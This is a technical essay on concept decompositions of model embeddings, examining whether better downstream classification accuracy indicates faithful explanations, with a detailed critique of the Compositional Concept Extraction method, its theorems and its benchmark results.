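# Concept decompositions of model embeddings: whether better classification means a more faithful explanation

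## What a concept decomposition is and what it can be faithful to

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the label "sphere". At each layer, the network represents the input as a list of numbers, called the input's embedding at that layer. People can seldom interpret the individual numbers. A concept decomposition is meant to make the embedding readable by rewriting it as a weighted sum of vectors, each standing for a named concept, such as "red" or "small bird". Researchers use these decompositions to explain a model's outputs and to find and correct its mistakes.

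An explanation of this kind is worth having only if it is true of the model, which is hard to check. A common substitute is to measure how well the concepts work for classification. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reported that compositional concepts, which combine properly so that "red" plus "sphere" gives "red sphere", also yielded better accuracy on four classification tasks. Whether this gain is evidence about the model depends on what the accuracy measures and what the decomposition is meant to be faithful to.

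### A red sphere in three numbers

Imagine a model whose embeddings have only three numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). The first number grows with the redness of the object, the second with its roundness and the third with the brightness of the background. A picture of a red sphere against black has the embedding (3, 4, 0). Now let the vector (1, 0, 0) stand for "red" and (0, 1, 0) for "sphere". These are concept vectors: directions in the space of embeddings that somebody takes to stand for concepts. The equation

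(3, 4, 0) = 3 × red + 4 × sphere

is a concept decomposition of the picture's embedding. Stein and colleagues define the term strictly. Every weight must be positive, and only concepts that are really in the picture may appear, exactly one from each attribute, an attribute being a group of mutually exclusive concepts such as the colours or the shapes. Most methods are looser than this and settle for a sum that comes close.

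A concept score measures how strongly a concept is present in an embedding. Stein and colleagues use the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the embedding and the concept vector divided by the product of their lengths. Here that gives 3/5 = 0.6 for "red" and 4/5 = 0.8 for "sphere". *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead divides the dot product by the squared length of the concept vector, which gives 3 and 4. These scores equal the weights in the sum only because the two vectors are at right angles. If we added a third vector for "tomato" that pointed partly in the direction of "red", the scores would count the shared part twice, while the weights would have to divide it between the two concepts. Classifiers normally take the scores as input, but the weights are needed to rebuild the embedding.

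### Where the vectors come from

Some methods start from concepts that a person has chosen. When labelled examples are available, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit a linear boundary between the embeddings of images that show the concept and those of images that do not, using 50 pairs per concept in their experiments. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary. A model such as CLIP places images and captions in one shared space, so a text description can replace the labelled images. For example, the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes.

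Other methods need no labels, but a person has to name the vectors afterwards. Clustering sorts the embeddings into groups and takes the centre of each group. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation represents each embedding as a sum of parts with no negative weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

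*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that these label-free methods all solve the same problem. They stack the embeddings into a matrix A, then find a matrix V of concept vectors and a matrix U of weights such that UVᵀ is as close to A as possible. The methods differ only in the constraints they put on U and V.

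The constraints affect which concepts each method can find. Clustering assigns each embedding a single concept, so it cannot break a red sphere into "red" and "sphere". Principal components tend to miss what all the images have in common. If every picture of a dog shows the head, "dog head" adds no variation and may not appear as a concept. On ten classes of ImageNet images, with a standard image network (ResNet-50), Fel and colleagues found a relative error in rebuilding the embeddings of 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for matrix factorisation and 0.66 for clustering. They also extracted the concepts repeatedly from different subsets of the images. Principal components, which had the lowest error, changed the most from subset to subset, scoring 0.38 on their instability measure, compared with 0.14 for matrix factorisation and 0.08 for clustering.

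*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that the same template covers methods that start from chosen concepts, since they too select a set of directions, but by a different criterion. It also stresses that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well. In the red sphere example, if (1, 1, 0) replaces the vector for "red" and (0, 1, 0) stays, the embedding (3, 4, 0) is exactly 3 times the first plus 1 times the second. Both weights are positive, so the arithmetic gives no reason to choose the pair that a person would recognise.

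### The post-hoc concept bottleneck model

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from one construction. Its ancestor is the network in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which learns from the start to predict concepts and then to predict the label from those concepts alone. That requires concept labels throughout the training data, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore proposed a post-hoc version that anyone can add to a finished network:

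1. Choose a layer, usually the last before the output, and freeze the network up to that point.
2. Assemble a bank of concept vectors, from labelled examples or from text.
3. Compute the concept scores of every training image. The map from embeddings to scores is the concept projection.
4. Train a new classifier on the scores, typically a linear one with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to zero.

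The classifier's coefficients then serve as the explanation. In a model for skin lesions, for instance, "blue-whitish veil" made a prediction of malignancy more likely, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of malignancy.

How much accuracy a bottleneck preserves depends on the concepts. On the skin-lesion images, eight concepts gave an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of ranking quality) of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, 170 concepts from labelled examples reached only 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% without a bottleneck. A bank of 527 concepts from text raised this to 60.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid that corrects the concept-based prediction with a linear function of the whole embedding. With the 170 labelled concepts, the hybrid reached 68.0%. That gain of sixteen points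 comes from the correction, which does not use the concepts, so it would be odd to credit the concepts with it.

Some of these comparisons are between two new classifiers. For CIFAR-100 and several other datasets, the "original model" is a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the frozen embeddings, and the "No concept" baseline of Stein and colleagues is the same kind of classifier.

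Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn against confusing bottleneck models with concept-based explanations. A bottleneck model is meant to replace the original model, while an explanation is meant to describe it. A bottleneck model that classifies well has therefore done its job, even if it describes the original poorly.

### Two tests of accuracy

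It follows that "accuracy" can refer to two quite different experiments.

In the new-classifier test, one computes concept scores, trains a new classifier on them for some task, and measures its accuracy on new inputs, called the downstream accuracy. In the frozen-head test, one rebuilds the embedding from the concepts, feeds it to the model's own head (the layers after the embedding, left unchanged), and compares the output with the head's output for the original embedding.

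Both tests rely on the layers that produce the embedding, but only the frozen-head test also involves the layers that turn the embedding into the model's output. Suppose the three-number model is a shape classifier whose head uses only the second number, roundness. A new classifier trained on the scores for "red" to sort pictures into red and not red may well be right every time, because the embedding contains redness. Yet redness has no effect on the model's output. The frozen-head test would show this, because the head gives the same answer when "red" is dropped from the sum.

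Kumar and Ahuja describe two older versions of the frozen-head test, from the methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. The ICE version rebuilds the embedding directly and measures how often the most likely class stays the same and how much the correct class's score changes. The ConceptSHAP version trains a small network to turn concept scores back into an embedding for the frozen head, so it involves some new learning. The method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) rebuilds the embedding from a sparse set of concepts, as a frozen-head test would, but then trains a new linear layer on the result. Because that layer learns its own coefficients, its accuracy is downstream accuracy.

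### Four things to be faithful to

Papers use the word "faithful" even less consistently than "accuracy". Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write that sparse autoencoders need to "decompose LM activations faithfully", and then measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the embedding. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept projection faithful if its scores are as close as possible to the true concept labels on the task's inputs. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate function, given only the explanation, reproduces the model's output for every input to the model.

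*FACE* (2025) requires the highlighted concepts to be the ones the model uses, and tests this by removing the most important concepts from the embedding and measuring how steeply accuracy falls. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) supports its claim that concepts are faithful by showing that their similarity to the embedding changes when the relevant part of the image is removed. Fel and colleagues, in a single paper, use "faithful" for rebuilding the embeddings, for matching their overall distribution, and for finding the concepts that matter to the output.

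These may not all measure the same quantity, even roughly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that mark which parts of an input were important, rather than concept decompositions. They show that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For example, suppose that either of two words in a review is enough for the model to call it positive, and that the explanation names one of them. The model still calls the review positive if we keep only that word, which makes the explanation look excellent, but also if we delete only that word, which makes it look worthless.

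Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified relation, and that anyone who uses a measure of it must justify the choices in that measure. Kumar and Ahuja instead hold to one formal definition and argue that measures that depart from it have made explanations look better than they are. For concept decompositions, Shanklin and colleagues' view seems the better starting point, because embeddings, labels and outputs are different kinds of things to match.

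The following sorting into four meanings does not come from any of these papers, and one could draw the lines elsewhere.

1. A decomposition is *faithful to the embedding* if the weighted sum of concept vectors comes close to the embedding. The usual measures are the relative error and the share of variance that the sum accounts for.
2. It is *faithful to the names* if the score for "red" is high when the input shows something red and low when it does not. Checking this takes concept labels for the inputs in question.
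3. It is *faithful to the output* if one can get from the concepts to the output that the model itself gives, including its mistakes. The test may use the frozen head or a simple surrogate, but the target is always the model's answer and never the correct one.
4. It is *faithful to the features* if the concept vectors are the directions out of which the model in fact builds its embeddings. This assumes that there are such directions, and for real models nobody has a list of them to check against.

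A decomposition can be faithful in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose we label the odd pair of vectors from before, calling (1, 1, 0) "red" and (0, 1, 0) "sphere". If weights may be negative, this pair rebuilds every embedding that the sensible pair does. But a blue sphere at (0, 4, 0) and a red cube at (3, 0, 0) both have a cosine score of 0.71 for "red", so the names are useless even though the decomposition is perfectly faithful to the embedding.

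Good concept names guarantee little about what affects the output, as the earlier example showed with a shape classifier that represented redness but did not use it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* makes the related point that when concepts are read out of a trained network, high accuracy on them is necessary for a correct interpretation but not sufficient, because it does not show how to change a single concept inside the model.

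A decomposition can also be faithful to the output without being faithful to the embedding, or the reverse. With a bright background, the red sphere's embedding might be (3, 4, 9). "Red" and "sphere" can rebuild only (3, 4, 0), which is a large error, yet a head that reads only roundness gives the same output. If the head instead multiplied the third number by a thousand, even a tiny error in that number would change the output greatly. A decomposition can also reproduce the output without any readable concepts. In one check, Kumar and Ahuja used the head's own weights as the concept vectors, which reproduces the output exactly but leaves a person with the same unnamed directions as before.

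In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial embeddings by mixing known feature directions. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

Stein and colleagues distinguish their work, which is about compositionality, from methods that aim at faithfulness. But they also say they take a trained model and try to "uncover the compositional concepts it learned", which is a claim about the model's features. Their results for the method include better downstream accuracy. If one set of concept vectors gives a new classifier higher downstream accuracy than another, is that evidence that the first set is more faithful to the embedding, the names, the output or the features?

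## How compositionality of concepts is defined and measured

In experiments by Stein and colleagues, the concepts that classified better came from a method designed to make concepts compositional. If compositional concepts are closer to the way the model represents its inputs, their higher accuracy might indicate faithfulness. That depends on what "compositional" means and whether the usual measures capture it.

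### Adding concepts

DebugML's *compositional concepts*, an online summary by the same research group, treats a concept as a set of symbols, so that the union of "small bird" and "white bird" is "small white bird". Let R be the function that assigns a vector to each concept. Stein and colleagues call R compositional if, for concepts cᵢ and cⱼ, there are positive weights wᵢ and wⱼ such that

R(cᵢ ∪ cⱼ) = wᵢ R(cᵢ) + wⱼ R(cⱼ)

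In the three-number model, "red" is (1, 0, 0) and "sphere" is (0, 1, 0). If the vector for "red sphere" is (3, 4, 0), the definition holds with weights 3 and 4. Suppose instead that the third number is nonzero only for red spheres, whose vector is (0, 0, 5). A classifier could then identify red spheres without error, but no weighted sum of the "red" and "sphere" vectors would equal the "red sphere" vector. The definition applies only to concepts from different attributes, since two colors such as "red" and "blue" do not combine into a composite concept.

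If the vector for a combined concept is the sum of the vectors for its parts, its score is the sum of their scores, up to a constant factor. For example, if the vector for "red sphere" is (1, 1, 0), the picture at (3, 4, 0), which scores 0.6 for "red" and 0.8 for "sphere", scores (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99 for "red sphere". Stein and colleagues expect this property to improve performance on downstream tasks.

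The idea comes from two earlier papers. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, starts from a definition in linguistics, under which a representation is compositional if some fixed operation turns the representations of the parts into the representation of the whole. Neural networks seldom satisfy this exactly, so Andreas measures how far they are from satisfying it with the tree reconstruction error. To compute it, one chooses an operation, such as addition, and a measure of distance, then searches for a vector for each part ("red", "sphere") so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the embeddings. The error is the average distance that remains.

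The evaluator has to choose the operation before measuring the error. Otherwise, if no two inputs have the same parts, the evaluator can always find an operation that maps each input's parts directly to its embedding. The measure is then useless because the error is zero for every model.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define compositionality as addition. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is the sum of one vector per attribute, with the same vector for "red" wherever red occurs. Equivalently, changing red to blue shifts the embedding by the same vector for a car as for a house. This condition is demanding because the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes must lie in a space of at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 dimensions, whereas nine unrelated vectors would span nine. When the condition fails, averaging finds the nearest set of embeddings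 that satisfies it. The vector for "red" is then the average over all red combinations minus the overall average. Trager and colleagues call the vectors found this way "ideal words".

Stein and colleagues' definition is looser because its weights may differ between pairs of concepts. For example, "sphere" could have a larger weight in a red object than in a blue one, which strict decomposability rules out.

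### Mean embeddings as ground truth

Since nobody can look up the vectors that a model uses for its concepts, Stein and colleagues use averages as a surrogate, and call them the ground truth. They worked with three small datasets in which every item has one label from each of two attributes:

- CLEVR: 1,001 computer-generated pictures of a single object, in one of three colours and one of three shapes.
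- CUB-sub: 261 photographs of birds, in three colours and three sizes.
- Truth-sub: 1,125 factual statements about three topics, each labelled true or false.

The image embeddings came from CLIP, and the statement embeddings came from the language model Llama-2 13B Chat. According to DebugML, the group subtracted the dataset's average embedding from every embedding and then took the mean over all items with a given label. The vector for "red" is the mean over the red objects, and the vector for "red sphere" is the mean over the red spheres. CLEVR has six base concepts and nine combined ones.

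Subtracting the average makes every vector relative to its dataset, so "small" means small compared with the other birds. Trager and colleagues show that some such step is necessary, because without it one could add any vector to every colour vector and subtract it from every shape vector without changing any colour-shape sum, so the vector for "red" could be anything.

A concept's mean embedding also reflects other attributes that tend to occur with the concept. Suppose that spheres have a roundness of +4 and cubes of −4, and that three quarters of the red objects are spheres. The mean roundness of the red objects is then +2, and the vector for "red" might be (3, 2, 0), which points partly towards "sphere". The proofs of Stein and colleagues assume that all combinations are about equally common, which one can arrange in generated pictures but not in existing photographs of birds.

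Stein and colleagues compared the directions of these mean vectors in all three datasets. In each, vectors from different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", were roughly orthogonal (at right angles, with a cosine similarity near zero), but vectors from the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue", were not. They concluded that these are the properties to look for in compositional concepts and built both into their extraction method, CCE.

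The part of this pattern that concerns a single attribute follows from the arithmetic. If the three colours are equally common, subtracting the average makes their vectors sum to zero, and three non-zero vectors that sum to zero cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are also equally long, each pair has a cosine similarity of exactly −0.5, whatever the model. The right angles between attributes are observed rather than guaranteed, but they are unsurprising because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal.

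### Whether right angles imply compositionality

Stein and colleagues offer a proof that the pattern is crucial for compositionality. In Theorem 3.1, they consider two attributes and assume that the vectors of the combined concepts are drawn independently from a high-dimensional normal distribution. They show that, with high probability, every base concept of one attribute is nearly orthogonal to every base concept of the other, while some concepts within each attribute are not orthogonal. In a corollary, they add that each combined concept is approximately a weighted sum of its base concepts, so "compositionality holds with high probability".

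The assumption is strange for this purpose. If the vectors are independent draws, the vector for "red sphere" has no more in common with "red cube" than with "blue cylinder", so the vectors for red objects share nothing that the word "red" could refer to.

Counting degrees of freedom shows how far such vectors are from compositional. Nine vectors have eight degrees of freedom around their average. Three colour vectors that sum to zero use two of these, and three shape vectors use another two. The remaining four describe what is specific to each combination. Independent draws spread their variance evenly over the degrees of freedom, so the sum of a colour and a shape captures only half of the variance among the nine vectors. Adjusting the weights does not help, because the best weights are already about one. The share is smaller for larger grids. With ten colours and ten shapes, the additive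 part has 18 of 99 degrees of freedom and captures about 18% of the variance. Trager and colleagues also count dimensions and conclude that "generic" embeddings will not be decomposable.

The last step of the corollary is mistaken. It treats the vectors for "red" and "sphere" as a complete set of axes for the "red sphere" vector, on the grounds that this vector correlates with them and not with the other base concepts. But a vector can correlate with two axes and still have half of its squared length in other directions, as the "red sphere" vector does here.

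So the theorem gives a reason not to rely on right angles, since they appear even among vectors that do not compose. Compositionality does not require them either. For example, suppose colour shifts the embedding by plus or minus (1, 0, 0) and shape shifts it by plus or minus (1, 1, 0). All four combinations are exact sums of their colour and shape shifts, although the two directions are only 45 degrees apart.

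Theorem B.5, in the appendix of the same paper, does not use random vectors. It assumes that the concept vectors have length one, that vectors from different attributes are orthogonal, and that each concept ranks the samples perfectly, meaning that anything red scores higher for "red" than anything that is not. Under these assumptions, the sum of the "red" and "sphere" vectors also ranks the samples perfectly, with every red sphere above everything else.

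This is false as stated. Suppose a red sphere scores 0.5 for "red" and 0.5 for "sphere", while a red cube scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.4 for "sphere". The assumptions hold, since the sphere scores higher than the cube for "sphere" and both objects are red. Yet the combined score is (0.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.71 for the red sphere and (0.9 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.92 for the red cube. The proof adds two differences and assumes both are positive, which is guaranteed only if the other sample lacks both concepts. Changing the weights would not fix this. If a blue sphere scores 0.4 for "red" and 0.9 for "sphere", no positive weights give the red sphere a higher combined score than both the red cube and the blue sphere.

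One can repair the theorem by requiring that the gap in "sphere" scores between spheres and other shapes be larger than the spread of "red" scores among red objects, and that the same hold with the two concepts exchanged. This condition may well hold for generated pictures of single objects, but it is doubtful for birds, where "white" and "large" come in degrees. Even the repaired theorem would show only that the sum ranks the samples correctly, not that the model's own vector for "red sphere" equals the sum.

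A better argument for orthogonality needs stronger premises. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what embeddings must look like if linear classifiers trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They require that the classifier can represent every combination, that training on any permitted subset of combinations makes it correct on the rest, and that classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities. For attributes with two values each, and for classifiers trained by gradient descent with a standard loss, they prove that the embeddings must then be sums of one part per attribute, with orthogonal directions for different attributes. The permitted subsets contain just over half of all combinations in one version of the result, and a single combination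 plus those that differ from it in one attribute in another.

Uselis and colleagues describe the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation and note that models like CLIP often fail on unusual combinations of familiar concepts. Real models therefore need not have the geometry the proof requires. They found that CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images alone, partly have it. The embeddings were partially additive, with nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts. Models with more of this structure also generalised better to combinations the classifier had not seen.

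Their result concerns the embeddings themselves and gives some reason to think that these have compositional structure. It does not show whether a particular extraction method has found that structure. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to extract concepts from a single image. It adopts the simpler claim, basing its method on both the equation and the orthogonality pattern from Stein and colleagues.

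### Two measures, and different winners

Stein and colleagues use two tests to compare extraction methods. The *compositionality score* adapts the error that Andreas introduced, and works as follows:

1. Take the embedding of a sample and look up its true labels, say "red" and "sphere".
2. Take the vectors that the extraction method found for these two concepts.
3. Find the non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of the two vectors as close as possible to the embedding.
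4. Record the distance that remains, and average it over all samples.

A lower score is better. For example, a red sphere at (3, 4, 2) gets weights of 3 and 4, which leaves (0, 0, 2) unexplained, so the distance is 2. Andreas fixes how vectors are combined and searches for the best ones, whereas this measure takes the vectors as given and fits only the weights, separately for each sample.

The other test is the *mean average precision* of predicting combined concepts from base concepts:

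1. Compute every sample's scores for the base concepts.
2. For each combined concept, train a linear model to predict from these scores whether a sample shows it.
3. Rank the samples by the model's prediction. Go down the ranking, note at each true red sphere what share of the samples so far were red spheres, and average these shares.
4. Average the result over all the combined concepts.

Higher values are better, and 1 is perfect. The reasoning is that if scores add up as the definition implies, a linear model should be able to predict the combined concept from its parts.

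The table gives the results of both tests. Besides the mean embeddings and CCE, it includes principal component analysis, clustering, dictionary learning (which builds each embedding from a few learned directions), matrix factorisation, the Concept Transformer (which learns concepts while training for a classification task) and random vectors.

| Vectors | Score, CLEVR | Score, CUB-sub | Score, Truth-sub | Precision, CLEVR | Precision, CUB-sub | Precision, Truth-sub |
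|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embeddings | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Principal components | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
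| Concept Transformer | 4.929 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.428 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE has the best compositionality score on all three datasets, but the best precision only on CLEVR. On CUB-sub, principal components (0.663), clustering (0.651) and dictionary learning (0.650) all have higher precision than CCE (0.648), and on Truth-sub, clustering (0.551) has higher precision than CCE (0.545). These margins are small, and the one on Truth-sub is well within the clustering method's variation between runs (0.017). Precision therefore does not favour CCE on the two datasets of real photographs and sentences. Stein and colleagues nevertheless rely on the compositionality score when they sum up which method finds the most compositional concepts.

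The tests measure different things, and principal components are the clearest example. On CLEVR, they rank second among the extraction methods by precision (a nearly perfect 0.981) but fourth by the compositionality score.

This is because the precision test trains a new classifier, a linear model, on the concept scores, and that model can undo many faults in the concept vectors. In the earlier example, (1, 1, 0) was labelled "red" and (0, 1, 0) was labelled "sphere". The linear model can recover redness by subtracting a multiple of one score from the other. Any two vectors that span the same plane give it the same information, so the test doesn't show whether the vector labelled "red" represents redness. If concepts that do well on this test also yield high downstream accuracy, that is hardly independent confirmation, because both measure how well a new classifier can use the scores.

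Random concept vectors also reach a precision of 0.568 on CLEVR, while a random ranking would have a precision of around 0.11 if the nine combinations are about equally common.

The compositionality score is somewhat stricter because its weights cannot be negative. For a red sphere at (4, 3, 0), the odd pair would need a weight of −1 on "sphere", so some distance remains. But for the red sphere at (3, 4, 0), the odd pair gets a perfect score of zero.

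The scores also raise doubts about using the mean embeddings as ground truth. On Truth-sub, the mean embeddings (3.743) do worse than CCE, dictionary learning and clustering. On CUB-sub, they do slightly worse than CCE, although CCE's vectors have an average cosine similarity of only 0.770 with them. If the mean embeddings are the model's true concepts, then other vectors can score better than the true concepts on these datasets. If they are not, then comparing a method with them only compares it with another method.

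### How much of the embedding the concepts explain

A score of 3.162 is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the length of the embeddings, which is also why the values for CUB-sub are so much lower than the others. The following estimate, which is approximate and not from the paper, uses the random vectors to convert the scores into a more readable form.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions explain almost nothing of an embedding, so the distance left over should be close to the embedding's full length. On CLEVR this is 4.925. The mean embeddings leave a distance of 3.162, so the share of the squared length that they explain is about

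1 − (3.162/4.925)² = 0.59

The same calculation gives 28% for CUB-sub and 26% for Truth-sub. It is approximate because the score averages distances rather than their squares, and because random vectors also explain a little. For CUB-sub, nearly three quarters of a bird photograph's embedding lies outside the directions for its labelled colour and size. Stein and colleagues repeated the CLEVR test with two other image models, and the same estimate gives 65% for a vision transformer and 61% for ResNet-50.

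The differences between the methods also look smaller on this scale. CCE explains 59% on CLEVR, compared with 53% for dictionary learning, the next-best method. It explains 29% on CUB-sub, compared with 25% for principal components, and 28% on Truth-sub, compared with 27% for dictionary learning.

The unexplained part may come from other content in the picture rather than a failure of composition. A photograph of a small white bird also shows a branch, a pose and a species, and the method has no vectors for these. The score therefore mixes how much else the embedding contains with how badly the labelled concepts add up. One could separate the two by averaging the embeddings of each combination, which removes most of what varies from picture to picture, and then applying the averaging method of Trager and colleagues to the nine means. The result would have to be compared with the value for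 unrelated vectors, since the method would explain half of their variance in a three-by-three grid.

*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) provides a precedent for such a baseline. It divides the tree reconstruction error by its value for randomly assigned attributes, on the grounds that some representations are inherently easier to decompose than others. Unlike drawing random vectors, shuffling the labels keeps the procedure for finding the vectors and removes only the labels' meaning.

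Measurements of compositionality need baselines because a low error can have causes unrelated to learned concepts. Andreas trained networks to recognise visual concepts, such as a digit on a black background, from two examples. The error was low at the start of training, when the representations still encoded little about the differences between inputs, then rose and fell again. Similarly, Trager and colleagues found that embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a red car" were roughly decomposable even when the text encoder's weights were random. The structure came from the repeated words in the captions. When they used strings without repeated words, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", only the trained encoder produced the structure. Showing that a model has learned something compositional about meaning therefore requires examples without repeated words.

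### Where addition fails

Some concepts, such as Stein and colleagues' example of "hot dog", are not combinations of their parts, however well a model represents them. Trager and colleagues found that the embeddings of idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" were less decomposable than those of ordinary word pairs. A good compositionality score would be a bad sign in these cases, because a decomposition that rebuilt the embedding of "hot dog" from "hot" and "dog" would misdescribe any model that represents the concept correctly.

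Sums also ignore order and grouping. Stein and colleagues point out that their concepts do not distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)". The problem is more serious with more than one object, since a red cube beside a blue sphere has the same four concepts as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Their CLEVR test does not include this case because each picture contains only one object.

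An experiment by Trager and colleagues, which involved no new classifier, shows most clearly how compositionality relates to the model's own behaviour. CLIP can label an image by comparing its embedding with those of candidate captions. MIT-States, a dataset of objects in various conditions, has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, which give 28,175 captions of the form "image of a [adjective] [noun]". Trager and colleagues replaced the caption embeddings with sums of ideal words, which took only 360 vectors. The share of images for which CLIP got both words right rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%, although accuracy on the adjectives alone rose from 17.1% to 19.2%.

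The ideal words approximate CLIP's caption embeddings, and on MIT-States they classified images better than the original embeddings did. Perhaps the averaging removed peculiarities of single captions that had caused errors. But whenever the ideal words label an image correctly and the full captions do not, the approximation fails to reproduce what CLIP does.

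## How compositional concepts are extracted and what they add to accuracy

Stein and colleagues' method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), needs no labels, but the user has to choose in advance how many attributes to look for and how many concepts and dimensions to give each one. CCE looks for all the concepts of one attribute together, inside a single subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent within embedding space). It then removes that subspace from the data and looks for the next attribute in what remains.

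### One attribute at a time

For each attribute, CCE works as follows:

1. Start from a random subspace and project every embedding onto it.
2. Sort the projected embeddings into clusters with spherical K-means, which assigns each point to the cluster centre with the most similar direction.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and turn the subspace slightly, so that the clusters become tighter and lie further apart.
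4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles. The cluster centres, written as vectors in the full space, are the attribute's concept vectors.
5. Subtract from every embedding its projection onto the subspace, and go back to step 1 for the next attribute.

Step 3 uses the Silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a dataset separates into clusters. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the Silhouette score is the average over all points. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart.

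Suppose that, in the three-number model, red objects have a redness of 3 and blue objects −3, while spheres have a roundness of 4 and cubes −4, with all four combinations equally common. We look for two concepts along a single line. If the line runs along roundness, every object lands on 4 or −4 and the Silhouette score is 1. If it runs diagonally between redness and roundness, the objects land in four places. Spherical K-means can only divide a line at zero, which gives a score of 0.56. CCE therefore favors a line that separates one attribute cleanly. After it removes roundness, a second pass can find redness.

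K-means always produces the number of clusters requested, so a third pass would return two more concepts whether or not the data contain them. If background brightness varies evenly from dark to bright, splitting it in the middle gives a Silhouette score of 0.63. The method would then return "bright" and "dark" as concepts, although the pictures do not fall into two separate groups.

There is a related danger in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where some subspaces show tight clusters that hardly exist in the full space. Stein and colleagues found that maximising the Silhouette score alone led to this kind of overfitting, so they added a second term. CCE maximises

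Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ)

where Z holds the embeddings, P defines the subspace and L assigns each embedding to a cluster. Cₖ is the centre of cluster k within the subspace, and Ĉₖ is the mean of the same cluster's embeddings in the full space. The second term rewards a subspace in which these two point the same way.

On CLEVR, removing this term lowered the average cosine similarity with the mean embeddings from 0.99 to 0.78 and worsened the compositionality score (the distance that the labelled concepts leave unexplained) from 3.41 to 3.81. Replacing the Silhouette score with a cross-entropy loss from earlier work on clustering lowered the cosine similarity to 0.89 on CLEVR and from 0.81 to 0.75 on Truth-sub, but made almost no difference on CUB-sub.

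These ablations also show that the CLEVR result is less stable than the main comparison suggests. CCE's compositionality score, where lower is better, is 3.163 in the main comparison, with no variation between runs. In the ablations, the same method on the same dataset scores 3.41, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which would rank it behind dictionary learning at 3.367.

CCE is also slow. On the largest text dataset it took more than two hours (7,947 seconds), compared with about three seconds for principal components and 16 minutes for matrix factorisation.

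### What the other methods enforce

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 paper on the image model DINO, compares the constraints that the usual methods impose. Clustering assigns a single concept to each embedding, principal component analysis requires orthogonal vectors, matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in the weights or the vectors, and sparse autoencoders use few concepts per embedding. The dictionary learning that Stein and colleagues tested also favours few concepts per embedding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that matrix factorisation relaxes the constraint of clustering, and that adding an orthogonality constraint turns it back into clustering.

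None of these constraints produces the pattern of the mean embeddings, which are roughly orthogonal between attributes but not within them. Principal components cannot produce it because they are all perpendicular to each other. Once the average is subtracted, the vectors for three equally common colours lie in a plane, and if they have equal length, they are 120 degrees apart. Two perpendicular axes can each come within 15 degrees of a colour, but the third colour is then 135 degrees from both. Similarly, in an earlier draft of the CCE paper from DebugML, the best-matching principal components had cosine similarities of 0.72 with "red" and 0.83 with "green", but only 0.08 with "blue".

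The lack of a separate vector for "blue" matters less for accuracy than for readability. Two axes fully specify a position in the plane, and a linear classifier can recognise blue by giving both axes negative coefficients, so it need not lose any accuracy.

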